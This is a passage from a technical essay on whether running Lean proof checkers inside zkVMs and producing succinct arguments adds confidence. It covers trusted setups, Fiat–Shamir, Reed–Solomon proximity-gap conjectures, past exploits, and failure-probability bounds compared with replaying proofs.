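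Precompiles are another gap. These are separate circuits that zkVMs offer for operations guests perform often, such as hashing, and they prove the whole operation efficiently. Most of them remain unverified, and Nethermind found a critical bug when it tried to verify a hashing circuit from the blockchain project Scroll. The SHA-256 circuit that Wang and colleagues suggested for macroLean is also a precompile, so the hash that identifies the stranger's file would depend on a circuit that the proofs about ordinary instructions don't cover.

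The Ethereum Foundation coordinates much of this work through its verified zkEVM project, because it wants Ethereum to accept succinct arguments instead of re-executing every block. zkSecurity describes the project's goal as zkVMs without bugs by 2027. Besides the proofs about instructions, the project supports Clean, a language inside Lean in which engineers both write a circuit and prove it correct. A circuit written this way needs no export tool. SP1's latest verification effort also uses Clean, but it exports the equations from the existing circuit and then expresses them in Clean, so it must still trust the export tool. Related libraries aim to formalise the security of the cryptographic protocols, but nobody has yet connected them to the code of a production system.

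No zkVM has an end-to-end proof that the verifier's "accept" implies a correct execution. Kolozyan and colleagues found that the lookup and permutation arguments, the proof systems and the verifiers are still largely unverified. A zkVM's arithmetic and logic are its best-verified part, but most of the failures described above happened elsewhere.

### How a kernel bug and a circuit bug come to light

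Anyone could open the file containing the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, shorten it and run it through other checkers. After the repair, people who had stored old proofs could recheck them all.

Someone who exploits a gap in a circuit sends only the argument, which looks like any other. The researchers who attacked SP1 chose claims that were obviously false or impossible, such as 42 being prime. As with the forged quantum circuit, a more plausible claim would have raised no suspicion. In Payy's case, people noticed because money disappeared. Protos' *DeFi hack attack* reports that a pseudonymous investigator spotted suspicious withdrawals before the company confirmed the theft. A false theorem causes no such loss, so it could remain accepted until someone found a counterexample or asked for the full proof.

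A forged argument sometimes contains evidence of the forgery. In the SP1 case, the argument's public values included the position of the next instruction. LambdaClass pointed out that the verifier's ordinary code could check that this position was zero, which would block new forgeries and expose any already stored. If a verifier merely omitted a check, as Dusk's did, its users can run the repaired version on the arguments they have kept.

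A missing equation in the circuit usually can't be remedied this way. Adding the equation changes the circuit, so arguments made for the old one no longer verify, whether honest or forged. The mathematician can't tell which kind the stranger sent and has to ask for a new argument. An honest stranger who has kept the proof can run the prover again. If the stranger has disappeared or lost the file, the mathematician has only the old argument and no way to find out whether a proof ever existed.

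## Cryptographic assumptions, trusted setup and the remaining chance of forgery

Even if nanoda is sound, the circuit has every equation it needs, and the verifier's code contains no mistakes, there are still arguments for false theorems that the verifier would accept, as in any argument system. The mathematician relies on the stranger being unable to find one. Finding one should require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible, knowing a secret that somebody promised to destroy, or being extraordinarily lucky.

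### What the main systems assume

PlonK, which macroLean uses for its small SNARK, and Groth16, which the Ix developers plan to use, both rely on elliptic curves. Anyone can quickly add a point G on such a curve to itself s times, even if s has 77 digits, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from the result. Recovering s is called the discrete logarithm problem. An operation called a pairing also lets a verifier check that two hidden numbers multiply to a third without learning any of them. STARKs instead rely on a hash function that behaves unpredictably and for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

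| | Groth16 | PlonK, in its usual form | Hash-based STARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Discrete logarithms and related problems on curves with pairings | The same | Finding collisions in a hash function |
| Setup | Secret randomness, partly new for each circuit | Secret randomness, reusable for any circuit up to a fixed size | No secret |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | Forgery becomes possible | Forgery becomes possible | No known break, but fewer bits of security |
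| Size | 128 or 256 bytes | Usually under 1 KB; about 4 KB in macroLean's tests | About 100 KB to several megabytes |

A Groth16 argument consists of three curve points, which take 128 bytes in compressed form or 256 bytes with both coordinates of each point written out. Its security proof assumes that discrete logarithms are hard and also that a cheater can combine the published points only through the standard operations on curve points.

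A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, which would let its owner forge Groth16 and PlonK arguments for any theorem. Google estimated that this computation would take 1,200 logical qubits for a curve about the same size as the ones these systems use. AI agents are now helping to reduce the estimated resources such attacks need. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) lists ecdsa.fail, a challenge in quantum circuit design, among the open challenges for AI agents that have already advanced research.

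Hash functions should resist quantum computers better, because the known quantum attacks on them only speed up a search. leanEthereum's *leanVM*, a small hash-based zkVM, combines signatures that its developers rate at about 124 bits of security against ordinary computers and 62 bits against quantum ones.

The date of an argument therefore matters. If the mathematician can show that a PlonK argument arrived in 2026, it will still be good evidence after somebody builds a large quantum computer, because nobody had one to forge it with then. A PlonK argument that first appears afterwards would not be evidence, because it could have been forged.

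When a prover compresses a STARK into a PlonK or Groth16 argument, the recipient takes on the assumptions of both systems:

```
chance of forgery  ≤  chance of forging the outer SNARK
                      + chance of forging the inner STARK
```

A cheater who can forge the outer SNARK doesn't need to produce a STARK. The compressed argument is therefore no safer against quantum computers than any other PlonK or Groth16 argument, and it needs a trusted setup even though the STARK didn't. It may also have fewer bits of security. Many such SNARKs use the BN254 curve, which cryptographers usually rate at around 100 bits, so compressing a 128-bit STARK with one of them lowers the security.

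### The secret behind a trusted setup

In Groth16 and PlonK, the prover describes the computation with polynomials, and the verifier in effect compares them at a single point, τ. As in a STARK, a false claim will almost certainly fail at a random point, but only if the prover doesn't know the point in advance. If τ were 5, for example, x² and x² + x − 5 would both equal 25, and a prover who knew τ could substitute one for the other.

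The setup therefore publishes τ only in hidden form, as a long list of curve points:

```
G,  τG,  τ²G,  τ³G,  …
```

A prover can combine these points to compute a new point that hides the value of a polynomial at τ. Recovering τ from the list requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, but whoever created the list may have kept τ.

With τ and the other secrets of the setup, the stranger could produce an accepted argument for any public values without having a proof. Inspecting the argument later could not expose the forgery, because someone with these secrets but no witness can produce Groth16 arguments indistinguishable from honest ones. Cryptographers use this same fact to prove that Groth16 is zero-knowledge.

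SP1 uses the same PlonK circuit for every guest, so a single leak would affect all theorems and all checkers. It would not reveal the secret proofs of honest senders.

To avoid relying on one person, projects generate the list in a ceremony. Each participant chooses a secret factor, uses it to transform the list left by the previous participant, and then destroys it. The final τ is the product of all the factors:

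```
τ = t₁ · t₂ · t₃ · … · tₙ
```

Suppose three participants calculate modulo 11, and the first and third conspire. They might know that their factors are 3 and 7, whose product is 10 modulo 11. The second factor could be any number from 1 to 10, and each choice gives a different τ, so the conspirators learn nothing about τ. It stays secret as long as one participant chooses a factor at random and destroys it, even if everyone else cheats. A participant who did this doesn't need to trust anyone else in the ceremony to have done the same.

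This reasoning requires each participant to have built on the previous list. Otherwise, the last participant could discard everyone's work and start again with a known τ. Participants therefore publish evidence that they updated the list correctly, and somebody has to check that evidence. Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, cites an early estimate for Powers of Tau, a widely used ceremony protocol, that checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a circuit with about two million multiplication gates. The protocol's designers expected the coordinator and interested outsiders to do the checking, not ordinary users. A recipient who doesn't check the updates is trusting those people to have checked them carefully, as well as trusting one participant to have been honest.

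Groth16 needs a second ceremony for each circuit, while PlonK can reuse one list of setup parameters for many circuits. If the Ix developers complete their planned Groth16 step, they will have to run this second ceremony for its circuit and repeat it whenever the circuit changes.

### How setups have gone wrong

The Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, disclosed a flaw in the setup behind the currency's original private payments. The setup ceremony had followed a 2014 paper's procedure, which mistakenly generated extra values. Honest provers never needed these values, and the files Zcash users downloaded omitted them, but they remained in the ceremony's public record. Anyone with that record could have turned an argument for one statement into an accepted argument for another, and so counterfeited coins, even though the participants had not leaked any secrets.

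The 2014 system had no security proof of its own, and confidence in its security rested mainly on its similarity to an earlier system that had one. In 2015, another researcher found a different mistake in the paper. The company's own cryptographers later tried to write a full proof and still missed the flaw. One of them, Ariel Gabizon, noticed it in March 2018. The company removed the record from its website and pretended the deletion was accidental. Only four people knew the real reason until October 2018, when Zcash switched to Groth16, which has several independent security proofs.

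The company believes nobody exploited the flaw, partly because the recorded total of coins in the private pool stayed above zero. Large-scale counterfeiting could have pushed the total below zero once people withdrew more coins than they had put in.

More recent failures were much simpler. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes how people exploited Groth16 verifiers in early 2026 at two blockchain services, the lottery Foom and the private payment pool Veil. The developers had skipped the circuit-specific part of the setup. Their software gives two parameters the same placeholder value, and a participant's contribution is supposed to change one of them. Because the two values stayed equal, anyone could forge an argument without knowing a secret.

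An attacker emptied Veil of 2.9 ETH, or about $5,000. Well-meaning hackers drained Foom before a criminal could, taking around $1.5 million according to zkSecurity, or $2.26 million according to Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* (2026). zkSecurity says these were the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. It admits that its auditors could have missed the mistake too, because clients often leave deployment out of an audit. Anyone can detect this failure by comparing the two parameters in the published verifying key, but the key does not reveal whether every participant kept their secret factor.

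### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets a server send its proof in a single message, but it also lets the server make unlimited attempts in private. In Freivalds' check of a matrix product with 40 random vectors, if the verifier picks the vectors, a server that sends a wrong product has less than one chance in a trillion of passing, and any failure exposes it. With Fiat–Shamir, the vectors come from a hash of the matrices, so the server can compute them itself, see whether the wrong product would pass, and if not, alter an entry and try again. It can expect a success after about a trillion attempts, and it sends the verifier only that one.

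Protocols with many rounds need more care. If the 40 vectors came one at a time, each from a hash that included a new message from the server, the server could vary each message until the next vector failed to reveal the error. This would take about two attempts per round, or around 80 in total instead of a trillion. Designers therefore have to show that a cheater has very little chance in each round, not just over the whole protocol.

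Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually model the hash function as a random function that everyone can query but nobody can write as a program. Real hash functions are programs, and in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this difference to attack a standard argument system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a circuit's output layer by layer. For any given hash function, they could construct a circuit and an argument for a false output that the verifier would accept. Their circuit computes the hash function internally, so its behaviour can depend on the challenge that the verifier will later derive. They could also replace any circuit with one that computes the same function but for which the verifier would accept an argument for a false output.

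Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are highly contrived. The attacker also has to choose the circuit, which the stranger can't do if the mathematician insists on a known circuit and an independently computed key for the guest.

This protection is good but may be incomplete. A circuit that verifies another argument has to compute the hash function to reconstruct that argument's challenges, so this part of the attack is normal in systems that compress or combine arguments. A proof checker also evaluates functions that appear in the stranger's file, which gives the stranger some control over what the guest computes. One therefore cannot dismiss the problem by saying that no sensible circuit would compute its own hash function, although neither fact amounts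 to an attack on a wrapped kernel run.

### What a number of bits means

Since the stranger can try in private, the mathematician has to multiply the chance of success per attempt by the number of attempts. Against a bound of 100 bits, a cheater who makes 2⁶⁰ attempts succeeds with a probability of at most

```
2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰
```

or about one in a trillion. A machine that made a billion attempts per second would need about 37 years for this many, and a thousand such machines would need about two weeks. Some systems make the prover solve a small hashing puzzle along the way, which makes every attempt more expensive.

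| Attempts | 80-bit bound | 100-bit bound | 128-bit bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁸ |
| 2⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million | 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion | 2⁻⁶⁸ |
| 2⁸⁰ | No protection | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁸ |

The difference between 80 and 100 bits could thus matter against a cheater with enough money and time. For many zkVMs, it has been unclear which number applied. In December 2025, Kadianakis warned in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that a system advertised at 100 bits might provide only 80, because mathematicians had just disproved some of the conjectures behind such figures.

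### The conjectures about error-correcting codes

For each column of the trace, a STARK prover commits to a list of polynomial values. This list is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, a classical error-correcting code. The code's rate, ρ, is the length of the original data divided by the length of the list, so at a rate of 1/2 the list is twice as long as the data. Two different codewords differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of their positions.

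A cheater, however, may commit to a list that isn't a codeword at all. The verifier can't read the whole list, so it runs a proximity test, often one called FRI, which looks at a few random positions. The test should reject any list that differs from every codeword in more than a fraction δ of positions. In a simplified version, each query exposes such a list with probability at least δ, so s queries all miss the problem with probability at most

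```
(1 − δ)ˢ
```

A larger δ gives more security per query, and fewer queries mean a smaller argument. For a rate of 1/2, this simplified count gives:

| Threshold δ | Mathematical support | Bits per query | Queries for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, half the code's minimum distance | Proved | 0.42 | 241 |
| 0.29, the Johnson radius 1 − √ρ | Proved up to this point | 0.5 | 200 |
| Just under 0.5, the limit 1 − ρ | Conjectured, then refuted in general | Almost 1 | Slightly more than 100 |

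Many projects chose parameters beyond the Johnson radius and assumed they were secure. If a system relied on the last row and made only 100 queries, the proved results would guarantee about 50 bits of security. Nobody has ruled out forging its arguments in 2⁵⁰ attempts, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to do it.

The conjecture matters when the verifier tests many lists at once. To test two lists f and g, the verifier picks a random number z from a finite field and tests only the combination f + z · g. This saves work but could hide an error, because f and g might both be far from the code while their combination happens to be close. A proximity gap limits how often this can happen. If the combination is close for at least a certain number a of values of z, then f and g must themselves be close to codewords, with their errors confined to a small common set of positions. For any other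 pair, the number of values of z that make the combination close is less than a, so in a field of q elements the chance of picking one is less than a/q.

Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, improved the proved bound on this number. Below the Johnson radius, the earlier bound on a grew like n², where n is the length of the list, and the new bound grows like n. If n is 2²⁵ and q is 2¹⁵⁰, then, ignoring constant factors, the bound on the error falls from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁵, which gives the same protocol 25 more bits of provable security with no change to its code.

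The paper's other main result refutes the conjecture that proximity gaps extend almost to the limit 1 − ρ while a grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that, for every fixed power, some Reed–Solomon codes violate this bound. For certain codes with a rate of 1/16, a jumps from roughly n to nearly n² as the threshold passes the Johnson radius, which is 3/4.

Two other groups published refutations in the same week of November 2025. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen disproved a stronger version of the conjecture. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three related conjectures behind FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, and proposed weaker replacements. The conjectures mattered to many production systems. Ben-Sasson and colleagues list SP1, RISC Zero, OpenVM and Zisk among the zkVMs that use FRI or plan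 to.

The refutations made the largest thresholds unsafe to assume, but they did not produce a forged argument for any of these zkVMs. The question remains open between the Johnson radius and the new limits, though Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe attacks on simple STARKs near the upper end of that range. The uncertainty may last because, as both they and Crites and Stewart showed, better proximity gaps would imply better bounds for list decoding, an older problem about how many codewords can lie near a given list of values.

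### Where the parameters stand now

zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates the cost of each way out. Moving to parameters with a full proof roughly doubles the size of an argument and the time to verify it but hardly affects the prover. Adopting the revised conjectures instead costs only 2 to 3 per cent. The measurements for leanVM fit the first estimate. At a rate of 1/2, a batch of signatures needs a 338 KiB argument with proved parameters and 176 KiB with conjectured ones, while the prover handles 1,319 signatures per second instead of 1,345.

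Doubling the file size matters little to someone who wants to know whether a famous conjecture is true. It matters more for blockchains, because every argument has to travel quickly across a network. The Ethereum Foundation nevertheless decided to require provable security. Kadianakis set zkVM teams a target of 100 bits of provable security and arguments of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, then 128 bits and at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the second deadline to early December and asked each team for a security argument covering the whole zkVM, including its memory, lookups and recursion, since components that are sound separately may not be sound together.

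By default, leanVM uses proved parameters and reaches about 124 bits of security. In August 2026, though, the Ethereum Foundation still described production systems as aiming for 128 bits, a level they would fully reach only if the conjectures held. A recipient should therefore ask whether an advertised number of bits is proved or conjectured and, if conjectured, whether the conjecture still stood after November 2025.

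Mathematicians are trying to shrink the unknown range from both sides. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the questions behind the Ethereum Foundation's one-million-dollar Proximity Prize. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proves strong positive results for codes with randomly chosen evaluation points, but zkVMs use highly structured points that make their calculations fast. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, July 2026) extends a version of the positive results past the Johnson radius for any choice of points.

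AI agents are working on the same problem, with Lean checking their proofs. In the Ethereum Foundation's better.codes challenge, launched in August 2026, participants use agents to raise the proved security of one set of code parameters towards 128 bits.

The ArkLib campaign's *The Million-Dollar Window* (2026) describes an earlier effort in which many agents worked in a copy of ArkLib, a Lean library about the security of succinct arguments. The agents found the first exact thresholds for certain codes, and they found and repaired a gap in a published argument for the bound below the Johnson radius. They did not settle the question for the codes that zkVMs use. The report is promotional in tone, but it lists the campaign's own mistakes, including a claimed result that the organisers withdrew when the supporting files turned out to be empty.

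### Machine-checked security proofs

The Zcash flaw survived because people relied on a proof for a similar system, and a proof assistant would not have allowed that. *ArkLib* describes a Lean library that formalises complete protocols, including FRI, WHIR and the Fiat–Shamir transformation. A companion library, VCV-io, models attackers who make random choices and query a hash function, so mathematicians can state precisely what a cheating prover may do.

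These theorems are about protocols as mathematical objects, while zkVM developers write most of their provers and verifiers in Rust. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* describes an attempt to connect the two for eight small targets in RISC Zero and in Plonky3, the toolkit that RISC Zero and SP1 rely on. In one case, engineers translated the Rust code for a step of FRI into Lean and compared it with ArkLib's definition of the same step. In another, an AI prover called Aleph proved two limits on how far one round of FRI may shrink the problem. Both limits are necessary for FRI to be sound, but proving them is far from proving that FRI's code rejects cheaters. The engineers also had to describe some external interfaces with axioms, and their tools couldn't handle Rust's "unsafe" code.

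*VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, is a more complete example at the protocol level. It presents a way to make hash-based arguments zero-knowledge, with machine-checked theorems in Lean about the method's soundness and secrecy. A stranger with a secret proof could use this instead of compression with PlonK. The argument would be much larger, but the mathematician would not have to trust a setup ceremony or rely on elliptic curves.

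The theorems have conditions, which the audit document calls "axiom classes". These conditions concern the minimum distance of the error-correcting code, several of its algebraic properties, and the existence of a "proximity generator", a way of combining lists that has a proximity gap. The machine-checked proofs would therefore have remained valid after the refutations of November 2025, but someone who applied them with a refuted threshold would no longer meet the conditions. The theorems describe an interactive protocol, so they don't cover the later step in which Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier's random choices.

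Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the formalisation under human supervision. Dalal recounts in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that this took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalising a proof often takes ten times as long as writing it by hand. The formalisation also uncovered an error in the paper, which had claimed perfect secrecy for a protocol with only statistical secrecy, where an observer could learn a negligible amount.

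Claude's proofs caused little trouble, since Lean rejects wrong ones, but its definitions were harder to get right. Claude sometimes defined a cheating prover that knew less in a given round than a real attacker would, and it swapped "for every" with "there exists" in statements about secrecy. Lean would accept a proof that the weakened prover always fails, but that wouldn't establish that a real attacker fails. The team found most of these mistakes only after building a tool that displayed each Lean definition beside the English version. Dalal now recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the AI.

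## Does wrapping a kernel run add confidence?

Suppose the stranger lets the mathematician choose between replaying the full proof file, believing someone else who says they have replayed it, and accepting a wrapped kernel run. A very cautious mathematician might replay the file and also check a wrapped run of the same checker. We can compare these options by listing what could go wrong in each and adding up the chances.

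### Adding up the ways to fail

A verifier accepts a false theorem only if something fails. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related. The chances below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | What fails | Illustrative chance, per million |
|---|---|---|
| S | The axioms, or the match between the formal statement and what the mathematician means | 1,000 |
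| K | The checker, because the sender exploits a bug in it | 200 |
| M | The computer that replays the proof | 50 |
| m | The computer that only verifies a succinct argument | 10 |
| R | The honesty or competence of the person who reports a replay | 10,000 |
| G | The guest, through a wrong key or anchor, a malformed input, or a compiler error | 300 |
| C | The circuit or the verifier's code | 500 |
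| X | The cryptography, including any trusted setup | 10 |

The four options then have these bounds, again per million:

```
replay                 S + K + M                       =  1,250
someone's report       S + K + M + R                   = 11,250
wrapped kernel run     S + K + m + G + C + X           =  2,020
replay and wrapped run S + K + min(M, m + G + C + X)   =  1,250
```

When the evidence is someone's report, M is the reporter's computer. In the last bound, a mistaken statement or a bug in the checker affects both the replay and the wrapped run. Any other failure has to happen twice, once in each, and the chance that both fail is at most the smaller of their individual chances. This holds only if the mathematician uses separate computers, because malware on a single computer could fake both results.

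S is large because people often get formal statements wrong. In the forum discussion *blockchain theorem bounties*, Fomin (2024) presented Theorem Marketplace, the play-money site that Hanson thought his exploit could have cheated. Bolton Bailey (not Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda) meant to offer a bounty there for a proof that π is transcendental. His formal version required that π not be a root of any polynomial, which is false because every number is a root of the zero polynomial. Bailey noticed within moments, but pointed out that real money would have been stuck because nobody could claim it. If a mistake instead made the statement too easy, the bounty would be paid for a proof that didn't establish the intended theorem.

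### What wrapping can remove

S and K are in all four bounds. If the stranger's file exploits a bug in nanoda, it does so just as well when nanoda runs inside a zkVM. Wrapping therefore can't reduce the risk of a checker bug, whatever numbers one chooses. Its bound is lower than the bound for replaying the same checker only if

```
G + C + X  <  M − m
```

With the illustrative numbers, the left side is 810 and the right side is 40.

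The difference M − m covers faults in the mathematician's own run of the checker. Replaying a large proof can take many minutes and several gigabytes of memory, which gives a hardware error more chances to change the result. Verifying a small SNARK takes a fraction of a second, and the mathematician can easily repeat it on a phone. If the prover's hardware makes an error, the trace will almost certainly violate an equation, and the prover will not produce a valid argument.

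Wrapping does not remove every fault beneath the checker, though. If a guest included a faulty number library, such as one of the old versions of GMP that Lean no longer accepts, the circuit would still prove the wrong calculation. The mathematician can deal with ordinary hardware errors with less work by replaying the proof on a second computer.

Adding a wrapped run to a replay lowers the risk by at most M, or 50 per million in this example. Adding a second, independently written checker could remove up to 200 per million, and a more careful reading of the statement could remove up to 1,000.

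Wrapping can be much better than an unsupported report because it replaces R with G, C and X. If the report comes from a stranger hoping for a prize, R may be far higher than the 10,000 per million assumed here. But if it comes from a trusted colleague and R is only 100, the bound for the report falls to 1,350, below the 2,020 for a wrapped run.

### Why a hostile sender makes multiplication unsafe

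The table's fixed probabilities describe accidental failures, but a hostile sender can examine every component and attack the weakest. In a wrapped kernel run, one exploitable flaw in the checker, the guest, the circuit or the verifier is enough for an attack to succeed. K then stands for the probability that this particular sender knows of a usable bug today, which depends on the sender's tools and potential gain.

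Carneiro made a similar objection in Fomin's discussion. Fomin wanted a blockchain to reduce the need for trust, but Carneiro replied that it would increase it, because every piece of code would become its own bug bounty. He recalled that the organisers of an earlier bounty scheme for theorems in Coq shut it down because people kept breaking it.

The Collatz disproof showed why one shouldn't multiply two checkers' error rates when the sender may be hostile. An example indicates how large the mistake can be. Suppose the mathematician uses two checkers, each with a K of 200 per million. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with a chance of 0.04 per million. Now suppose instead that 2 per cent of senders have an AI model that finds an exploitable bug in any given checker 1 per cent of the time, while other senders find nothing. Each checker still fails with a chance of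 200 per million, but both fail with a chance of

```
0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01  =  2 per million
```

This is 50 times the figure for independent failures, even though the two bugs are unrelated. If the checkers share a bug, the chance could be as high as 200 per million.

In January 2026, Rute repeated Chris Bailey's claim that nanoda and Lean's official checker had never had a known bug in common. Three days later, James Hanson posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both, using a different trick for each. For the official kernel, he reused his malformed number. For nanoda, he put a line break in the name of a later declaration, and the export format of the time let nanoda read the rest of the name as a new entry. This entry replaced Fermat's Last Theorem with the trivial statement that 0 ≤ n.

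Chris Bailey objected that nanoda had correctly checked a valid proof of 0 ≤ n and would have printed that statement on request. He was right, but a recipient who saw only "accepted" from both programs would have been misled. The new export format prevents this by encoding names safely.

The mathematician can make the replays independent by choosing who runs them at random, so the stranger can't predict the choice. Suppose 50 people will replay proofs and five of them are corrupt. If the mathematician picks five of the 50 at random after the file arrives, the chance of picking all five corrupt ones is 1 in 2,118,760. The choice has to stay secret until the five have reported, or the stranger could bribe them. Random selection makes R tiny but doesn't reduce K unless the five people use different checkers.

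### Secret proofs

The best reason to wrap a kernel run is that the proof must stay secret. Wang and colleagues give the example of proprietary software, where a proof that the program is correct may reveal how it works. The developers of *Ix* hope that people will sell proofs without first revealing them to buyers.

Often the sender only needs to keep the proof secret temporarily. A mathematician who fears losing credit can publish a hash of the proof now and the proof itself later. In Fomin's discussion, Adam Kurkiewicz proposed this for bounties, with a waiting period during which the earliest matching hash would win. Producing a hash takes almost no computation and doesn't require anyone to trust a circuit.

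A seller can also have a few referees, bound by a confidentiality agreement, replay the proof with different checkers and report only the result. Google could similarly have asked outside specialists to examine its secret quantum circuits, though more people would then have seen the circuits.

Wrapping is therefore hard to replace only when the proof must stay secret indefinitely and the two sides can't agree on a referee. Even then, the mathematician may eventually be able to replay the proof, because the stranger can leave the proof file with a lawyer who will release it if someone finds a bug. The mathematician can then use macroLean's `input_hash` to check that it is the right file.

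### Blockchains and evmlean

A contract on a blockchain is a program that can hold money and pay it out automatically. It can't interpret a mathematician's report, and running Lean inside it would normally take far too much computation. Fomin's first version relied on an oracle, a program outside the blockchain that checked the proof and sent the result to the contract, so users had to trust whoever ran the oracle.

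Miguel Marco suggested using a SNARK of a checker's run instead. Bolton Bailey estimated that verifying a SNARK on Ethereum would take 200,000 to 500,000 gas (Ethereum's unit of computing work) and cost about $18 at November 2024 prices.

Fomin considered two other options. One was to have many people replay the proof and have the contract combine their answers, but someone would have to pay them. The other was to port Lean to Ethereum, which he called "completely unrealistic".

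Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a partial implementation of this idea, a Lean kernel written in Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts. It runs on the Ethereum virtual machine, so any blockchain that uses this machine can replay the check. Since the blockchain's nodes run the checker themselves, the contract needs neither an oracle nor a SNARK. The bound no longer includes G, C and X, but it gains a term for failures of the blockchain, which would also apply to a SNARK verified there. K may be higher, because evmlean is new and few people have studied it.

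Evmlean gave no wrong answers on the Arena's tests that have an expected result. It rejected 86 of the 97 invalid proofs, accepted 106 of the 150 valid ones, and declined the rest. It supports nested inductive types, the feature behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It also rejected the test based on OpenAI's recursor exploit, although this took 2.2 minutes.

Evmlean's main limitations are size and speed. The compiled program is 61.6 KB, which exceeds Ethereum's current contract size limit, so for now it needs a test network or another blockchain with a higher limit. Ethereum's developers are considering raising the limit to 64 KB. Evmlean took 9.5 seconds to check a valid 256 KB file that the official kernel checks in about 0.05 seconds. It declined even the Arena's "init-prelude" test, a 3.6 MB file that contains only the most basic part of Lean's library. It could probably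 check macroLean's test theorems, whose Lean proofs are at most 61 KB, but not a theorem that depends on much of Mathlib.

For larger theorems, a contract could delay payment. Bolton Bailey suggested holding every payout for about a week and letting a group of key holders recover the money if someone discovers a proof of False. If the claimant also has to publish the proof, anyone can replay it during that week. A delay doesn't work for a contract that has to act immediately, but a prize for a theorem is rarely that urgent.

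### Large libraries and the break-even point

Wrapping saves the recipient time only if verifying the argument is faster than replaying the proof. Verification takes about 0.28 seconds with macroLean, which is slower than replaying its small test theorems. By the Lean Kernel Arena's measurements, a replay takes that long for a file of around 3 MB with the official kernel, and perhaps 24 MB with nano-lean, the fastest checker. These figures are rough because the two sets of measurements come from different machines.

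Mathlib is far beyond both points. Verifying a SNARK would be about 7,200 times as fast as replaying Mathlib with the official kernel and 225 times as fast as replaying it with nano-lean. The recipient also doesn't have to download the 5.9 GB export, which takes about eight minutes at 100 megabits per second.

Somebody has to produce the argument first. Let P be the proving time, r the time for one replay, v the time for one verification, and N the number of recipients. Wrapping saves time overall if

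```
P + N·v  <  N·r,      so      N  >  P / (r − v)
```

P in the table is the Ix developers' estimate of 37 to 45 GPU hours for Init, scaled up for Mathlib in proportion to the official kernel's checking time.

| What the recipients check | Checker they would otherwise use | One replay | Recipients needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity of addition | Official kernel | 2.6 milliseconds | No number is enough |
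| Init | Official kernel | 66.9 seconds | 2,000 to 2,400 |
| Mathlib | Official kernel | 33.7 minutes | 2,000 to 2,400 |
| Mathlib | nano-lean | 63 seconds | 64,000 to 78,000 |

These numbers probably favour wrapping, because they treat an hour on a GPU as equal to an hour on an ordinary processor core, although the GPU hour usually costs more. But a checker as fast as nano-lean might also take less computation to prove when run as the guest, which would lower the figure in the last row.

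A widely used library could have enough users to pass these thresholds. But its maintainers keep changing it, and each version needs a new argument, even if the prover can reuse parts of the old one. Most users download the compiled library anyway to build on it. They can also rely on the maintainers' public checks. In January 2026, Kim Morrison set up a daily run of nanoda on Mathlib. Anyone who doubts the reported result can repeat the run, which keeps R low.

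For the stranger's single theorem and a single mathematician, wrapping saves no time overall.

### Several checkers in one argument

A prover could run several checkers on a proof file in a zkVM and produce one argument that all of them accepted it. This would reduce K, because the stranger would need a file that every checker wrongly accepts. The largest technical risk of an ordinary replay is a bug in the one checker the mathematician runs, and this is the only use of wrapping considered here that could lower that risk.

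However, a single gap in the circuit would let the stranger forge every checker's acceptance at once. Even if the extra checkers reduced K to zero, the illustrative bound for the wrapped run would be 1,820 per million, still above the 1,250 for replaying with one checker. The checkers might also share a compiler. Replaying the file with the same set of checkers avoids these problems and takes far less computation.

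If the stranger won't release the file, running several checkers in one argument is still better than running a single checker. For each checker, the guest must compute the theorem's anchor from what that checker read, and confirm that all the anchors match. Otherwise, as in Hanson's example, one checker might accept Fermat's Last Theorem while another accepts 0 ≤ n.

### Can a kernel certify the cryptography that certifies it?

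Engineers verified SP1's equations in Lean. Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025), an early step in that work, covered the chip for addition and subtraction. macroLean runs a Lean checker inside SP1, so a Lean kernel certifies part of the system that certifies the checker's run.

Whether this is circular depends on how the mathematician comes to believe the theorem about SP1. Suppose the theorem states that SP1's circuit accepts only correct runs. If the mathematician replays the theorem's proof with the kernel, the reasoning is not circular, because the kernel supports the theorem about the circuit, and the circuit then supports the stranger's argument.

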